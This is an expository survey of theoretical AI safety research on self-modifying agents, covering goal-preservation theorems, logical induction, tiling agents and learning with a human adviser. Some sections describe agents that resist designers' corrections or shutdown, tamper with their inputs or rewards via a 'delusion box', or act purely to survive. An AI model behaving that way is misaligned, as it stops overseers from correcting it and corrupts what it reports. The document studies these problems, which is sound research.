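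The ignorant robot expects to keep delivering after the rewrite, so it rates the actions equally and may rewrite its goal by accident. It could damage itself in other ways for the same reason. For example, a Mars rover that treats its computer as separate from the landscape has no special reason to protect the computer from rocks.

The realistic robot counts the 0.8 from the present hour and nothing after it, so it refuses. The general proof goes one step at a time, starting from the assumption that the present policy is the best possible by the original goal. The present policy does not choose a candidate that would do worse than the original policy after some possible next observation, because that choice would lower the expected total. The next policy must therefore also be the best possible by the original goal, and the same reasoning applies to the one after that.

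The theorem guarantees that behaviour stays equally good by the original goal, but the program itself may change. If the "always satisfied" robot kept delivering out of habit, the rewrite would also be worth 8, and the realistic robot might accept it. This is useful because some changes make a program faster without altering what it does. Designers don't have to penalise self-modification in the utility function and then find a way to exempt the good changes.

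In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had already proved that an agent of roughly this kind keeps its present policy. He assumed that the environment could not read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent would change its policy only for a strict improvement, as the Gödel machine does. His result depends heavily on the second assumption, under which even the ignorant robot in the table would keep its goal, because its two values are equal. But if the rewrite also sped up the present hour's deliveries and raised their score to 0.81, the ignorant robot would value the rewrite at 8.01 and accept it, while the realistic robot would value it at 0.81 and still refuse. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not need the strict-improvement rule, and covers every realistic agent that chooses optimally, however it breaks ties.

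### What the agent must be able to do

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists three assumptions behind the result, including that the agent uses a model of the world to predict what will happen and judges the predictions by its present utility function. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards, are "model-free". They learn which actions have led to reward, without predicting and judging the consequences.

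The agent must also be able to predict how a change will affect its later behaviour. Q-learning, a common method, fails here because it values each action as if the agent would make the best choice at every later step, even after a change that would prevent it from doing so. Finally, the utility function must not favour self-modification. This is easy to check in a function written by hand, but may be hard in one learned from data.

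The theorem avoids the Löbian obstacle only because it assumes that the agent knows how good each successor would be. As Fallenstein and Soares pointed out, predicting a successor's behaviour is hard, especially when the successor is more capable than the agent. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions modify it, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. A real robot would have to learn that driving into a puddle can change its software.

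The agent must also take every possible event into account. If it considers an event impossible, it expects to lose nothing by adopting a successor that would react disastrously to that event. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability.

### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can keep its utility function and still defeat the function's purpose. Everitt and colleagues imagine an AI that plays chess by typing its moves, and whose utility is the reward it receives. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to the maximum forever. A realistic agent would not use the command, because its later self would have no reason to win. But the theorem does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to receive rewards for games it hasn't won, which would leave its utility function unchanged but give it false input.

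Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this problem with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. They compare agents that seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions or knowledge, and argue that all would use the box except the knowledge seeker, which would learn nothing about the world from made-up observations. They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. The reward seeker then behaves like an agent whose only aim is survival.

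In other work that Hibbard describes, Orseau and Ring consider an agent that picks whichever next program it values most but cannot affect the hardware that runs it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops this separation between the agent and its hardware. The environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. Real robots are in this position, since a forklift can crush their computers and a technician can reprogram them. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers only changes that the agent itself makes.

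Hibbard addresses the delusion box by basing the utility function on the agent's model of the world, which the agent builds from both its actions and its observations. In one of his examples, an agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts a variable that can be true or false. If it observes the variable's true value, it can be certain on three steps out of four and must guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it keeps feeding itself false observations, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it does not use the box. The incentive to observe accurately disappears in a perfectly predictable world, because an agent that has learned the rules no longer needs to look. Hibbard shows that the approach works in two small examples but does not claim a proof for agents in general.

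### When the agent is only nearly rational

The realistic agent always makes the best choice by its own estimates, and no real system does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that whether an almost perfect agent is almost as safe depends on the kind of imperfection. Errors in what the agent knows or wants cause a loss that does not grow over time, but small errors in its choices can let its performance collapse.

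Take errors of choice first. Suppose the agent's opening choice, including the successor it picks, is worth at most ε less than the best available. The researchers ask how much of the value still attainable at step t the agent may then be losing. Their bound on the expected loss is:

loss at step t ≤ the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ)

The bound grows because of discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at the start. The opening choice may lose up to ε in value measured at the start, so the loss at step t can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The bound stops growing at 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible loss.

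With γ at 0.9, the robot can attain at most 10. If ε is 0.01, its first choice is within 0.1% of that maximum.

| Hours since the start | Largest expected loss | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 0.24 | 2.4% |
| 50 | 1.9 | 19% |
| 66 | 10 | 100% |

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. In a version of their example, the robot works perfectly for 66 hours, replacing its program every hour with one that follows the same plan, and then stops for good. Judged from the first hour, losing everything after hour 66 reduces the plan's value by 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or slightly less than 0.01, which is within the permitted error. For a more patient robot, with γ at 0.99 and an opening choice again within 0.1% of the maximum, the bound would allow a total loss only after about 690 hours.

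A robot with a fixed program that stays within ε of the best choice in every situation would never lose more than ε. This guarantee fails if the robot can modify itself, because its first program may stay within ε of the best choice and still choose a successor that doesn't. Discounting therefore allows later versions to make larger and larger errors.

The bound also limits only the average loss. Suppose the first parcel of the day has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being red, and the robot adopts a successor that would never deliver again if that happened. The expected loss is about 0.001 × 9, or 0.009, which is within the allowance of 0.01. But if a red parcel comes first, the robot loses nearly everything, so a small ε does not protect against a rare trap.

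If the agent instead optimises perfectly but has imperfect knowledge, its loss is bounded however many times it modifies itself. If its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The bound includes a factor of two because the agent may both underrate the best policy and overrate the one it chooses. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2, or 2% of the maximum. If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε, the bound is 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With the same numbers, this is about 1.65, or 17% of the maximum.

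These losses don't build up, because the agent judges every successor by the same slightly wrong standard. It refuses any change that would make things worse by that standard, so it keeps the original error but adds no new ones.

Impatience, the other imperfection studied, can cause a large loss even though self-modification doesn't make that loss any worse. An impatient agent discounts the future more heavily than it should. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.999 and the agent uses 0.99. It then gives the first 69 steps about as much weight as all later steps together, so it may give up everything after step 69 for the sake of those first steps. Measured by the right discount factor, it can lose about 87% of the attainable value this way.

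The exponential result describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every imperfect agent will decline this way. Their model leaves out people who could check and repair the robot, and who would soon notice if it stopped working after 66 hours. A gradual loss of performance, or one that only showed in rare situations, could go unnoticed for longer. Tětek and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to change itself. A collapse in the distant future would hardly matter to people who cared about the future as little as the agent's discount factor implies, but designers often discount to make the calculation manageable and may care a great deal about what happens after hour 66.

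### Good and bad goals alike

Even when every assumption holds, the argument implies only that the agent will try to preserve whatever goal it already has. If the agent that learned to collect keys in the chest experiment were realistic, it would try to preserve its interest in keys. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to correction as a drawback of realistic agents. If the designers discover that they wrote the wrong utility function, the agent will resist the repair just as they would want it to resist sabotage.

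An ignorant agent acts as if no change will ever affect its behaviour, so it has no reason to resist one. Because of this mistake, it can damage itself by accident, and its owners can correct it. Teaching it to predict the effects of changes makes its goal more secure but also gives it a reason to obstruct its owners.

A realistic agent may also remove useful parts of its own design. Suppose the robot starts with a provisional goal and is supposed to revise it in response to customer complaints. The current goal doesn't reward satisfying a revised one, so the robot has a reason to switch off the learning. It might also delete a routine that occasionally sends it down an untried aisle, because it currently estimates that the detour wastes time. It would then never discover a shortcut.

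One way to soften this is to make the agent uncertain about its goal and let it treat people's behaviour as evidence about that goal. If someone reaches for the off switch, the agent may conclude that they want it to stop, and let them switch it off. The literature review describes this approach, but notes that such an agent may ignore a shutdown command when it judges that the person is probably making a mistake. Researchers disagree about whether that is a flaw.

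## Can an agent learn to trust its own later judgement?

A realistic agent cannot work out in advance every choice its successors will make, but it must still be able to judge those successors to protect its goal. People in this position rely on general confidence. An accountant expects the total she will calculate tomorrow to be right, although she cannot prove that she never makes mistakes. A robot might rely on the same kind of confidence if it could express it as a probability.

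Ordinary probability theory lets a reasoner be unsure about a coin it hasn't seen, but not about the result of a calculation it hasn't done. Suppose the robot has the full code of a new planner and wonders whether the planner will finish a certain list of orders within a million steps. The answer follows from the code by logic alone, but the robot may not have had time to work it out. By the usual laws of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

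### Prices on mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives a statement 75% must buy or sell the share at 75 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

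The traders are computer programs that buy and sell at these prices. A trader's computing time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. A value or loss is possible if it results from some way of labelling statements true or false that fits what the prover has established so far. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

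This condition forces the prices to reflect any pattern that a fast program could find. Suppose the new planner finishes every list within a million steps, but the robot keeps pricing that claim at 60 cents for each new list. A trader can buy one share, wait for the prover to confirm the claim, collect $1 and buy the next. It gains 40 cents each time and never risks more than 60, so its profit has no limit. In a logical inductor the price must therefore approach $1, even for new lists that the prover has not reached yet. Where no fast program can find a pattern, the prices settle at the observed frequency, so the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents for late digits of π.

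Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to compute such prices. They require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader cannot switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither. For a single trader, the algorithm searches for prices close to that point and limits the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so its total gain stays below $1. To handle all traders, the algorithm combines them into one large trader, adding more each day and capping each one's losses. Prices that prevent the large trader from exploiting the market also prevent its members from doing so.

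### Confidence in later beliefs

Suppose that on day n the robot considers a claim φₙ, and that it will consider the claim again on some later day. The theorem on self-trust then has this form, for any probability p:

Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) × Iₙ ] ≳ p × Eₙ[ Iₙ ]

Eₙ is the value the robot expects on day n. 1(φₙ) equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Iₙ is 0 if the robot's later probability for the claim is at most p, rises gradually from 0 to 1 in a narrow band just above p, and is 1 above that band. The sign ≳ means the left side may be less than the right, but only by an amount that tends to zero as n grows.

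With p at 90%, the robot in effect expects that when its later self is more than 90% sure of a claim, the claim will be true at least 90% of the time. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that by next week it will be more than 90% sure that the new planner never runs out of memory. It must then already assign a probability of at least 18% (0.9 × 0.2) to both becoming that sure and the claim being true, even if it considers the claim unlikely today.

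The theorem rules out more than a predictable drift in the robot's opinions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reasoner that puts a claim at 50% and expects to learn the truth tomorrow but draw the opposite conclusion. It will give the claim 0% if it is true and 100% if it is false. Tomorrow's probability averages 50%, so the reasoner expects no change on average, but it has good reason not to trust what it will believe tomorrow. The self-trust theorem excludes this as a lasting pattern. The later probability has a 50% chance of exceeding 90%, so there should be at least a 45% chance that it exceeds 90% and the claim is true, but in this example there is no chance of both.

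### How this avoids Löb's theorem

A logical inductor avoids Löb's theorem because it assigns a high probability to its own conclusions being true instead of proving that they are. Its trust in its own judgement is only approximate.

The approximation matters because of self-referential sentences such as "tomorrow I will give this sentence less than 50%". If the robot learned that tomorrow's probability would be 50% or more, it should conclude that the sentence is false. A strict rule that told it to adopt its later opinion exactly would make it give the sentence at least 50%, which leads to a contradiction. To avoid this, Iₙ changes gradually, so the robot can use its later probability only to limited precision. Over a series of such sentences, its probabilities approach 50%, so closely that no fast trader can tell on which side of 50% each will fall.

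A similar compromise applies to consistency. A logical inductor that works with ordinary arithmetic becomes confident that no contradiction will turn up in proofs of any length it can compute. It never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent in general, because the axioms neither prove nor refute that statement and the inductor keeps its probability strictly between 0 and 1. Any program could reach the same confidence about proofs of limited length by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction, but a logical inductor also learns to assign a low probability to the consistency of inconsistent theories, often long before anyone could find the contradiction.

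So the robot can rely on its reasoning in practice without the certainty that Gödel and Löb showed it cannot have. Unlike the strictly logical robot, it has no standing reason to stop its later self from revising its current opinions.

### Why the guarantee holds only in the limit

The definition of a logical inductor allows a trader to make a finite profit, and a finite number of bad prices can give a trader only a finite profit. The robot would therefore still count as a logical inductor if someone replaced its prices for the first million days with random numbers. The theorem limits how the robot behaves in the long run, but it doesn't guarantee good prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of learning are poor, and describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

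Rare events make the problem worse because the theorem compares two expected values, and dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in that comparison. Suppose the left side falls short by 0.01 and p is 90%.

| Chance that the later self is over 90% sure | Guaranteed chance that the claim is then true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 1% | No guarantee |

An error that hardly matters for everyday questions can thus remove all protection in a situation that arises once in a hundred cases, and traps are likely to be among these rare situations.

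The guarantee also covers only the same inductor after more days of computation. It applies to a robot that delays its decision to think about a candidate for longer, but not to the beliefs of a different reasoning program that the robot installs. The claims must belong to a series that a fast program can write out, such as one claim for each new list of orders, so the guarantee does not cover a single decision about whether to change the planner tonight.

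### From beliefs to actions

A logical inductor can form excellent beliefs, but it makes no decisions, not even about which statements to focus on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of forum posts, lists two attempts from the summer of 2018 to extend tiling to agents based on logical inductors. The first, from June, contains a theorem by a researcher named only as Sam. The second, "Probabilistic Tiling", appeared in August and was described as a "preliminary attempt".

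Sam's agent chooses between two actions at every step, forever. A utility function gives each infinite sequence of actions a score between 0 and 1. The function must be computable. It must also be continuous, which means a long enough opening stretch of actions fixes the score to any desired precision. Late actions can change the score only slightly, so the two options would eventually look equally good. The proof avoids this by rescaling the utility at every step to keep the differences visible. The traders have access to the agent's past actions. The agent takes the action with the higher expected utility, according to its inductor.

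The theorem compares the agent with a script, a list of actions that some fast program can write out without input from the agent. In the long run, the agent expects no real gain from letting the script take over for a fixed number of steps, c. The proof starts with a single step. The agent's choice there is at least as good as the script's because the agent picks the action it rates higher. For each further step, the agent uses what it expects to believe at that point, and logical induction ensures that its present expectations agree with those later ones.

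The proof assumes that the agent is competent in unfamiliar situations. The agent must learn that "whatever I choose" is worth as much as the particular action it does choose, even if its last few actions had been different. This fails in a hostile environment that predicts the agent's action and penalises only that action. Either action could have scored well if the agent had not been about to take it, but "whatever I choose" always scores badly, so the agent would have a good reason to change itself.

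A script is also a poor stand-in for a new planner, because a planner reacts to blocked aisles and late deliveries. The proof requires the agent to write out its rival's actions in advance, so the rival cannot look at its surroundings or use the agent's prices.

Extending the result beyond a fixed number of steps is also hard. When c is 20, the agent's estimates have to become accurate for about a million possible sequences of the last 20 actions. If c keeps growing, new sequences may appear faster than the agent can learn accurate estimates for the old ones. The robot might be sure that spending a year rearranging the shelves would be worthwhile, but still not start because, for each of the 365 days, it slightly doubts that it will carry on.

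Some obstacles concern what the agent can know. It gets no feedback on planners it never installs, so it may never discover that it has underrated one. If it estimates the value of a long series of actions by conditioning on taking them, it has to divide by a tiny probability, which makes the estimate unstable. If its later self will have forgotten something it knows today, it can't safely defer to that self's opinion. The agent also has to keep track of itself through a rewrite, or it may keep estimating the consequences of actions by a program that no longer controls the robot.

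Sam's setting also cannot describe an environment in which somebody responds to a prediction of what the agent will do, because the utility depends only on the actions. Such predictions can make many ordinary agents want to rewrite themselves.

### An agent with nothing to gain from rewriting itself

Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a bet. Someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks you for $10. On tails, she gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. An ordinary agent that has seen heads keeps its money, since it now gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, though, it would have expected to gain $45 on average from being an agent that pays (½ × $100 − ½ × $10). It would therefore have rewritten itself to pay if it could, so its original way of deciding does not tile.

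An updateless agent doesn't need the rewrite. When it observes something, it gives the response it would have committed to beforehand, even if another action looks better given the observation. It chooses that response using its prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything, so it pays in the bet. Wei Dai introduced this approach in 2009, and it has two versions.

The proof is simpler for an agent that chooses a complete policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. If success depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, then for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so self-modification can never be strictly better. The proof takes a few lines, but Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying. An agent that has settled every response at the start has no later judgement to trust, and no real system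 could do that calculation.

The more realistic version chooses one response at a time, while unsure what it would do in other situations, so it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, it expects $4 from red and only $2 from green, so it presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to change how it decides.

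Demski and colleagues prove a tiling theorem for this version under five assumptions that exclude such cases. Suppose the robot is on its charger tonight and can change how it will respond to a blocked aisle tomorrow, so that it will take the long way round even if it would otherwise have chosen differently.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a modification. |
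| Fine-Grained Fairness | Modifying is worth exactly as much as going through the same outward motions without modifying, given that the agent will later respond in the same way of its own accord. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects the later response that belongs to the best pair of choices to achieve the full value of that pair, even if it does not know which response that is. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair. |
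| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by the updateless rule, though it need not know what the rule will select. |

The proof uses them in turn. By fairness, forcing the long way round is worth the same as pretending to make the change tonight and then taking the long way anyway. This cannot be worth more than the best available pair of an action tonight that modifies nothing and a response tomorrow. Because the robot has faith in the best pair, it expects to get that pair's full value if tomorrow's response is the one in the pair. By coordination, its own rule would select such a response, and the robot knows it will follow the rule. Leaving the decision until tomorrow is therefore worth at least as much as forcing it tonight.

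The robot thus does not strictly prefer to modify itself. It may be indifferent, so the theorem does not rule out changes that the robot expects to make no difference. The robot also judges everything by its own prior and utility function, so it will leave a bad prior in place as readily as a good one.

The assumption about the best pair is very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unrefereed draft that builds on the theorem, says the theorem requires a coherent prior and logical omniscience, meaning that the agent's probabilities obey every law of probability and that it knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. Logical omniscience removes the usual reason for self-improvement, because people replace a planner when it misses good routes, and a logically omniscient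 planner would never miss one.

Demski and colleagues call their results "mathematical sketches" and the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". They hope to loosen those limits but expect some to remain, because an agent that makes a permanent change never reaches a point when it has seen all the consequences.

They propose to replace omniscience with logical induction, but logical induction fits badly with updatelessness. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They would like the agent to use what it learns by thinking whenever that is to its advantage. Updateless agents can already do this with evidence from observation. Suppose the coin in the bet may be biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent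 takes them into account, and pays if it puts the chance of heads below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent ignores them. Nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to do the same for a program that learns by computing for longer. Even describing what such a program has "observed" is difficult, because a full list of its later beliefs is longer than any sentence to which it currently gives a probability.

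### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience* instead examines how much harm the agent's mistakes can do. The draft shows that if the agent underestimates the value of its own best choice by at most ε, its preference for any modification is also at most ε. Mistakes about coordination and about its own decision rule add to this limit, so errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 allow a preference of at most 0.04.

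To shrink its errors, the draft's agent learns from many rounds, testing hypotheses that each recommend a pair of choices and predict the reward. A hypothesis gains influence over the agent's choices when following it earns the reward it predicted. Under the draft's conditions, the agent's average error over all rounds so far tends to zero, and so does its average preference for modifying itself.

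The average error can tend to zero even if serious errors never stop. Suppose the robot badly misjudges a modification on nights 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 nights it has done so 100 times, or 1% of the time. After a million nights it has done so 1,000 times, or 0.1% of the time. The number of errors has no upper limit, and the theorem doesn't predict when the next will occur. This is acceptable if each error only slows the warehouse for a day and the owners can restore the old planner in the morning, but if even one error is a trap, a low average over later nights doesn't help.

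The draft also keeps several assumptions about the structure of the problem. Modifications still change only one response, and fairness still has to hold. The robot's choice tonight must carry no information about its response tomorrow, and one choice must be best tonight whatever that response is. The draft also assumes that the truly best action is not a self-modification, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. It remains to show that the agent's estimates catch up with the truth, which requires the inductor to track rewards accurately and be well calibrated about the comparisons that matter. According to the draft, omniscience is not needed at all in environments where tonight's choice and tomorrow's response are independent, but the proof also uses the other assumptions.

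It offers two ways to do without independence. In the first, the agent checks that its action is best whatever its other response would be. It then has no lasting preference for modification, but this holds only among policies that pass the check, and the best policy may not be one of them. In the second, the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. This removes the assumptions about which choices are best. The agent never has to carry out an irreversible modification as an experiment, because fairness makes each modification worth the same as some pair of ordinary actions.

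But ordinary actions can also be irreversible. A robot that has to try everything repeatedly must sometimes turn a corner without being able to see. The method also assumes that each combination's average reward stays the same over time, which would be false if a combination had put the robot out of service.

All these results leave the inductor in place. If the successor had its own inductor, there would be two sets of prices, and the draft lists this case as an open question. It is a central case for self-improvement, because a robot that replaces its reasoning program replaces the thing whose later judgement it had learned to trust.

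Demski now studies a version of this question. According to *Abram Demski*, his profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, he gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and works on when one logical inductor should trust another. In his model, one inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the other represents progress in AI. This fits the broader aim that Demski and colleagues set for tiling research. They want to know when an AI can trust its successor, when people can justifiably trust an AI, and when an AI would be content to let people change it or shut it down. They say that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they offer significant practical advice on any of these questions.

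## Can an adviser or an earlier version decide which changes are safe?

A robot that cannot predict what a new planner will do can install it and find out. This is sensible for most changes, but not for traps, such as a change that wipes the robot's memory or sends it down a stairwell, because the robot can never use what it learns from them.

A person or a trusted earlier version of the system with prior knowledge of the danger could make the decision instead.

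### Two updates that look alike

Suppose the robot must install one of two updates, A or B, every night. One keeps it working, and it earns a point the next day. The other burns out its control board, so it never earns a point again. The robot can't tell which is which by inspecting anything beforehand.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example of this form to show that no algorithm can learn the right behaviour in every world. A robot breaks if it starts with A when B is the safe update, or with B when A is. Choosing by coin toss gives it a 50% chance of breaking on the first night in either world.

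Theorists measure such losses as regret, the difference between what the learner can expect to earn and what it could have earned if it had known from the start which world it was in. Over 1,000 nights, the robot's regret is about 500 in at least one of the two worlds, and over a million nights it is about 500,000. An algorithm counts as learning if its regret grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per night shrinks towards zero. If the bad update lost the robot only a day's work, the robot would try it at most once and its regret would never exceed 1.

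Most guarantees for learning algorithms avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either assume that the world resets after each one or compare the learner only with the best it could still do after its earlier choices. Under the second approach, a robot with a burnt-out control board adds no further regret, because it can't do anything. Kosoy notes that algorithms built to meet such guarantees in a wide enough range of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter.

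In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any computable environment. They proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

However, an agent can have low regret and still be in danger. If a fair coin toss in the robot's world determined each night which update was destructive, even an agent that knew everything about that world except the next toss would break half the time. A robot that broke equally often would have no regret, because no agent could do better.

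Traps are easy to overlook in software because engineers can usually restore a saved copy. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, point out that rolling back a robot's software does not repair an object it has damaged. Grippers wear and calibration drifts, so each candidate the robot tries adds to the wear. A sensor that checks the result may confirm a firm grip but miss a crushed parcel, and the robot will then learn to grip that way again. Even the old planner may work less well once restored, because it was tuned to a gripper that has since worn down. The robot studies Luo and colleagues review have not yet isolated any gains from recursive improvement, but wear and breakage already affect ordinary learning by trial.

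### Handing over the dangerous decisions

The robot cannot solve the two-update problem without some prior knowledge. Kosoy argues that people have this knowledge for any task they can do, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. In her scheme, the robot gets this knowledge from an adviser. At each step, the robot either acts on its own or delegates. If it delegates, the adviser chooses the action, and the robot observes the choice and its result.

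The robot starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world responds to actions and how the adviser behaves. The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the adviser is "sane" under every hypothesis. A sane adviser never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and in every situation it has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. The adviser can otherwise be mediocre, because ε may be small. In a discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy contrasts this with a related scheme in which the best action must be the adviser's most likely one.

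The robot may take an action on its own only if the adviser might take it under every hypothesis not yet ruled out. A sane adviser never enters a trap, so such an action is safe whichever of those hypotheses is true. In the two-update example, the robot cannot install A on its own on the first night, because in one of the two worlds A is destructive and the adviser would never install it. The robot delegates to the adviser, who installs A. This rules out that world, and from then on the robot installs A without asking.

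In general, the robot picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps, and then picks again. It delegates whenever it cannot yet confirm that the plan's next action is safe. It also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

Calls for advice become rare because the robot learns something from each one. Suppose it wants to take aisle seven because that route is best under hypothesis 1, but under hypothesis 2 the adviser would never go there. If the adviser takes aisle seven, hypothesis 2 is false. If the adviser avoids it, hypothesis 1 becomes less likely. With ε at 10%, the chance under hypothesis 1 that the adviser would pass up aisle seven 44 times in a row is less than 1%. The robot has only a finite list of hypotheses to tell apart, so it eventually has no more questions worth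 asking.

The formal bounds depend on how far ahead the robot cares. Let H be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so that H is roughly the number of steps that matter to the robot. With everything else fixed, the bounds grow as follows:

total regret ∝ H³ᐟ⁴

number of calls for advice ∝ H¹ᐟ⁴

If H becomes 10,000 times larger, the bound on regret grows 1,000-fold and the number of calls to the adviser grows only tenfold. So as H grows, the share of the attainable value that the robot loses and the share of steps on which it needs help both tend to zero. The robot can also do much better than its adviser. For example, if every action is safe, an adviser who chooses at random still counts as sane, but a robot that always delegated to that adviser would do no better than random.

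The bounds are too loose to be useful in practice. They contain an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, ε is 10% and there are two actions and ten hypotheses, the bound on regret is uninformative until H exceeds about 28 million steps, which is nearly a year at one step per second. With a thousand hypotheses, the time required is more than two trillion years. The robot may learn far faster than the worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee it. There is also a small chance that the robot will drop the true hypothesis and walk into a trap. The designers must choose H in advance, and the proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

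Later work removes some of these limits. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs to get the overall chance of avoiding it. They show that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking its mentor for ever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless, both the regret and the rate of asking can tend to zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to worlds with infinitely many states, where the agent must apply what it learns in one state to similar ones.

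### When the decision is about the robot itself

Kosoy's wider research programme treats harmful self-modifications as traps, because they are often irreversible. At first, the AI would only propose changes to itself, each with a written explanation of why the change is safe and useful, and the adviser would decide whether to allow it. To keep the explanations honest, the AI would choose only from explanations the adviser might have written.

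No theorem yet shows that this works. Kosoy's 2019 result covers a robot whose program stays fixed while it acts on the world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) still lists traps as an open problem. When there are traps, finding the best plan can take an impractical amount of computation, even with a handful of simple hypotheses. It is also unclear what successful learning should mean when no algorithm can succeed in both of two mirror-image worlds. One proposed approach starts from actions known to be safe and gradually extends the list, but with a rich set of hypotheses it can identify new safe actions only approximately.

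The assumptions about the adviser also become harder to believe. A foreman who knows the traps of driving a forklift may not know those of planning code. He may also act safely alone but dangerously when he takes over halfway through a plan he doesn't understand. Kosoy suggests that the adviser keep a diary of his reasoning, which the AI would have to continue in the same style. The scheme also assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it and that the adviser is always available. If the adviser decided only once an hour, a simple version of the proof would have to treat every possible hour of behaviour as a separate action, and the bound would grow exponentially.

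An agent can avoid some traps without an adviser. In the discussion of the 2023 agenda, a reader pointed out that a good enough model of the world may predict both a trap and some harmless effect that the agent can test. For example, if the robot suspects that a planner cuts corners too fast, it can run the planner at walking pace and measure the turns. This works only for dangers that the robot's model can predict.

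### Letting each version help check the next

If a foreman cannot judge a new planner alone, the planner's predecessor might help him. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a general scheme that trains an AI on hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones.

Each round has two steps. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives these to several copies of the current AI, and combines the answers. The foreman might ask one copy whether the new planner ever exceeds the speed limit, and another what it does when the network fails. This team is slower than a single copy but can answer harder questions. In distillation, people train a new AI to give the team's answers directly. The new AI replaces the old copies in the next round.

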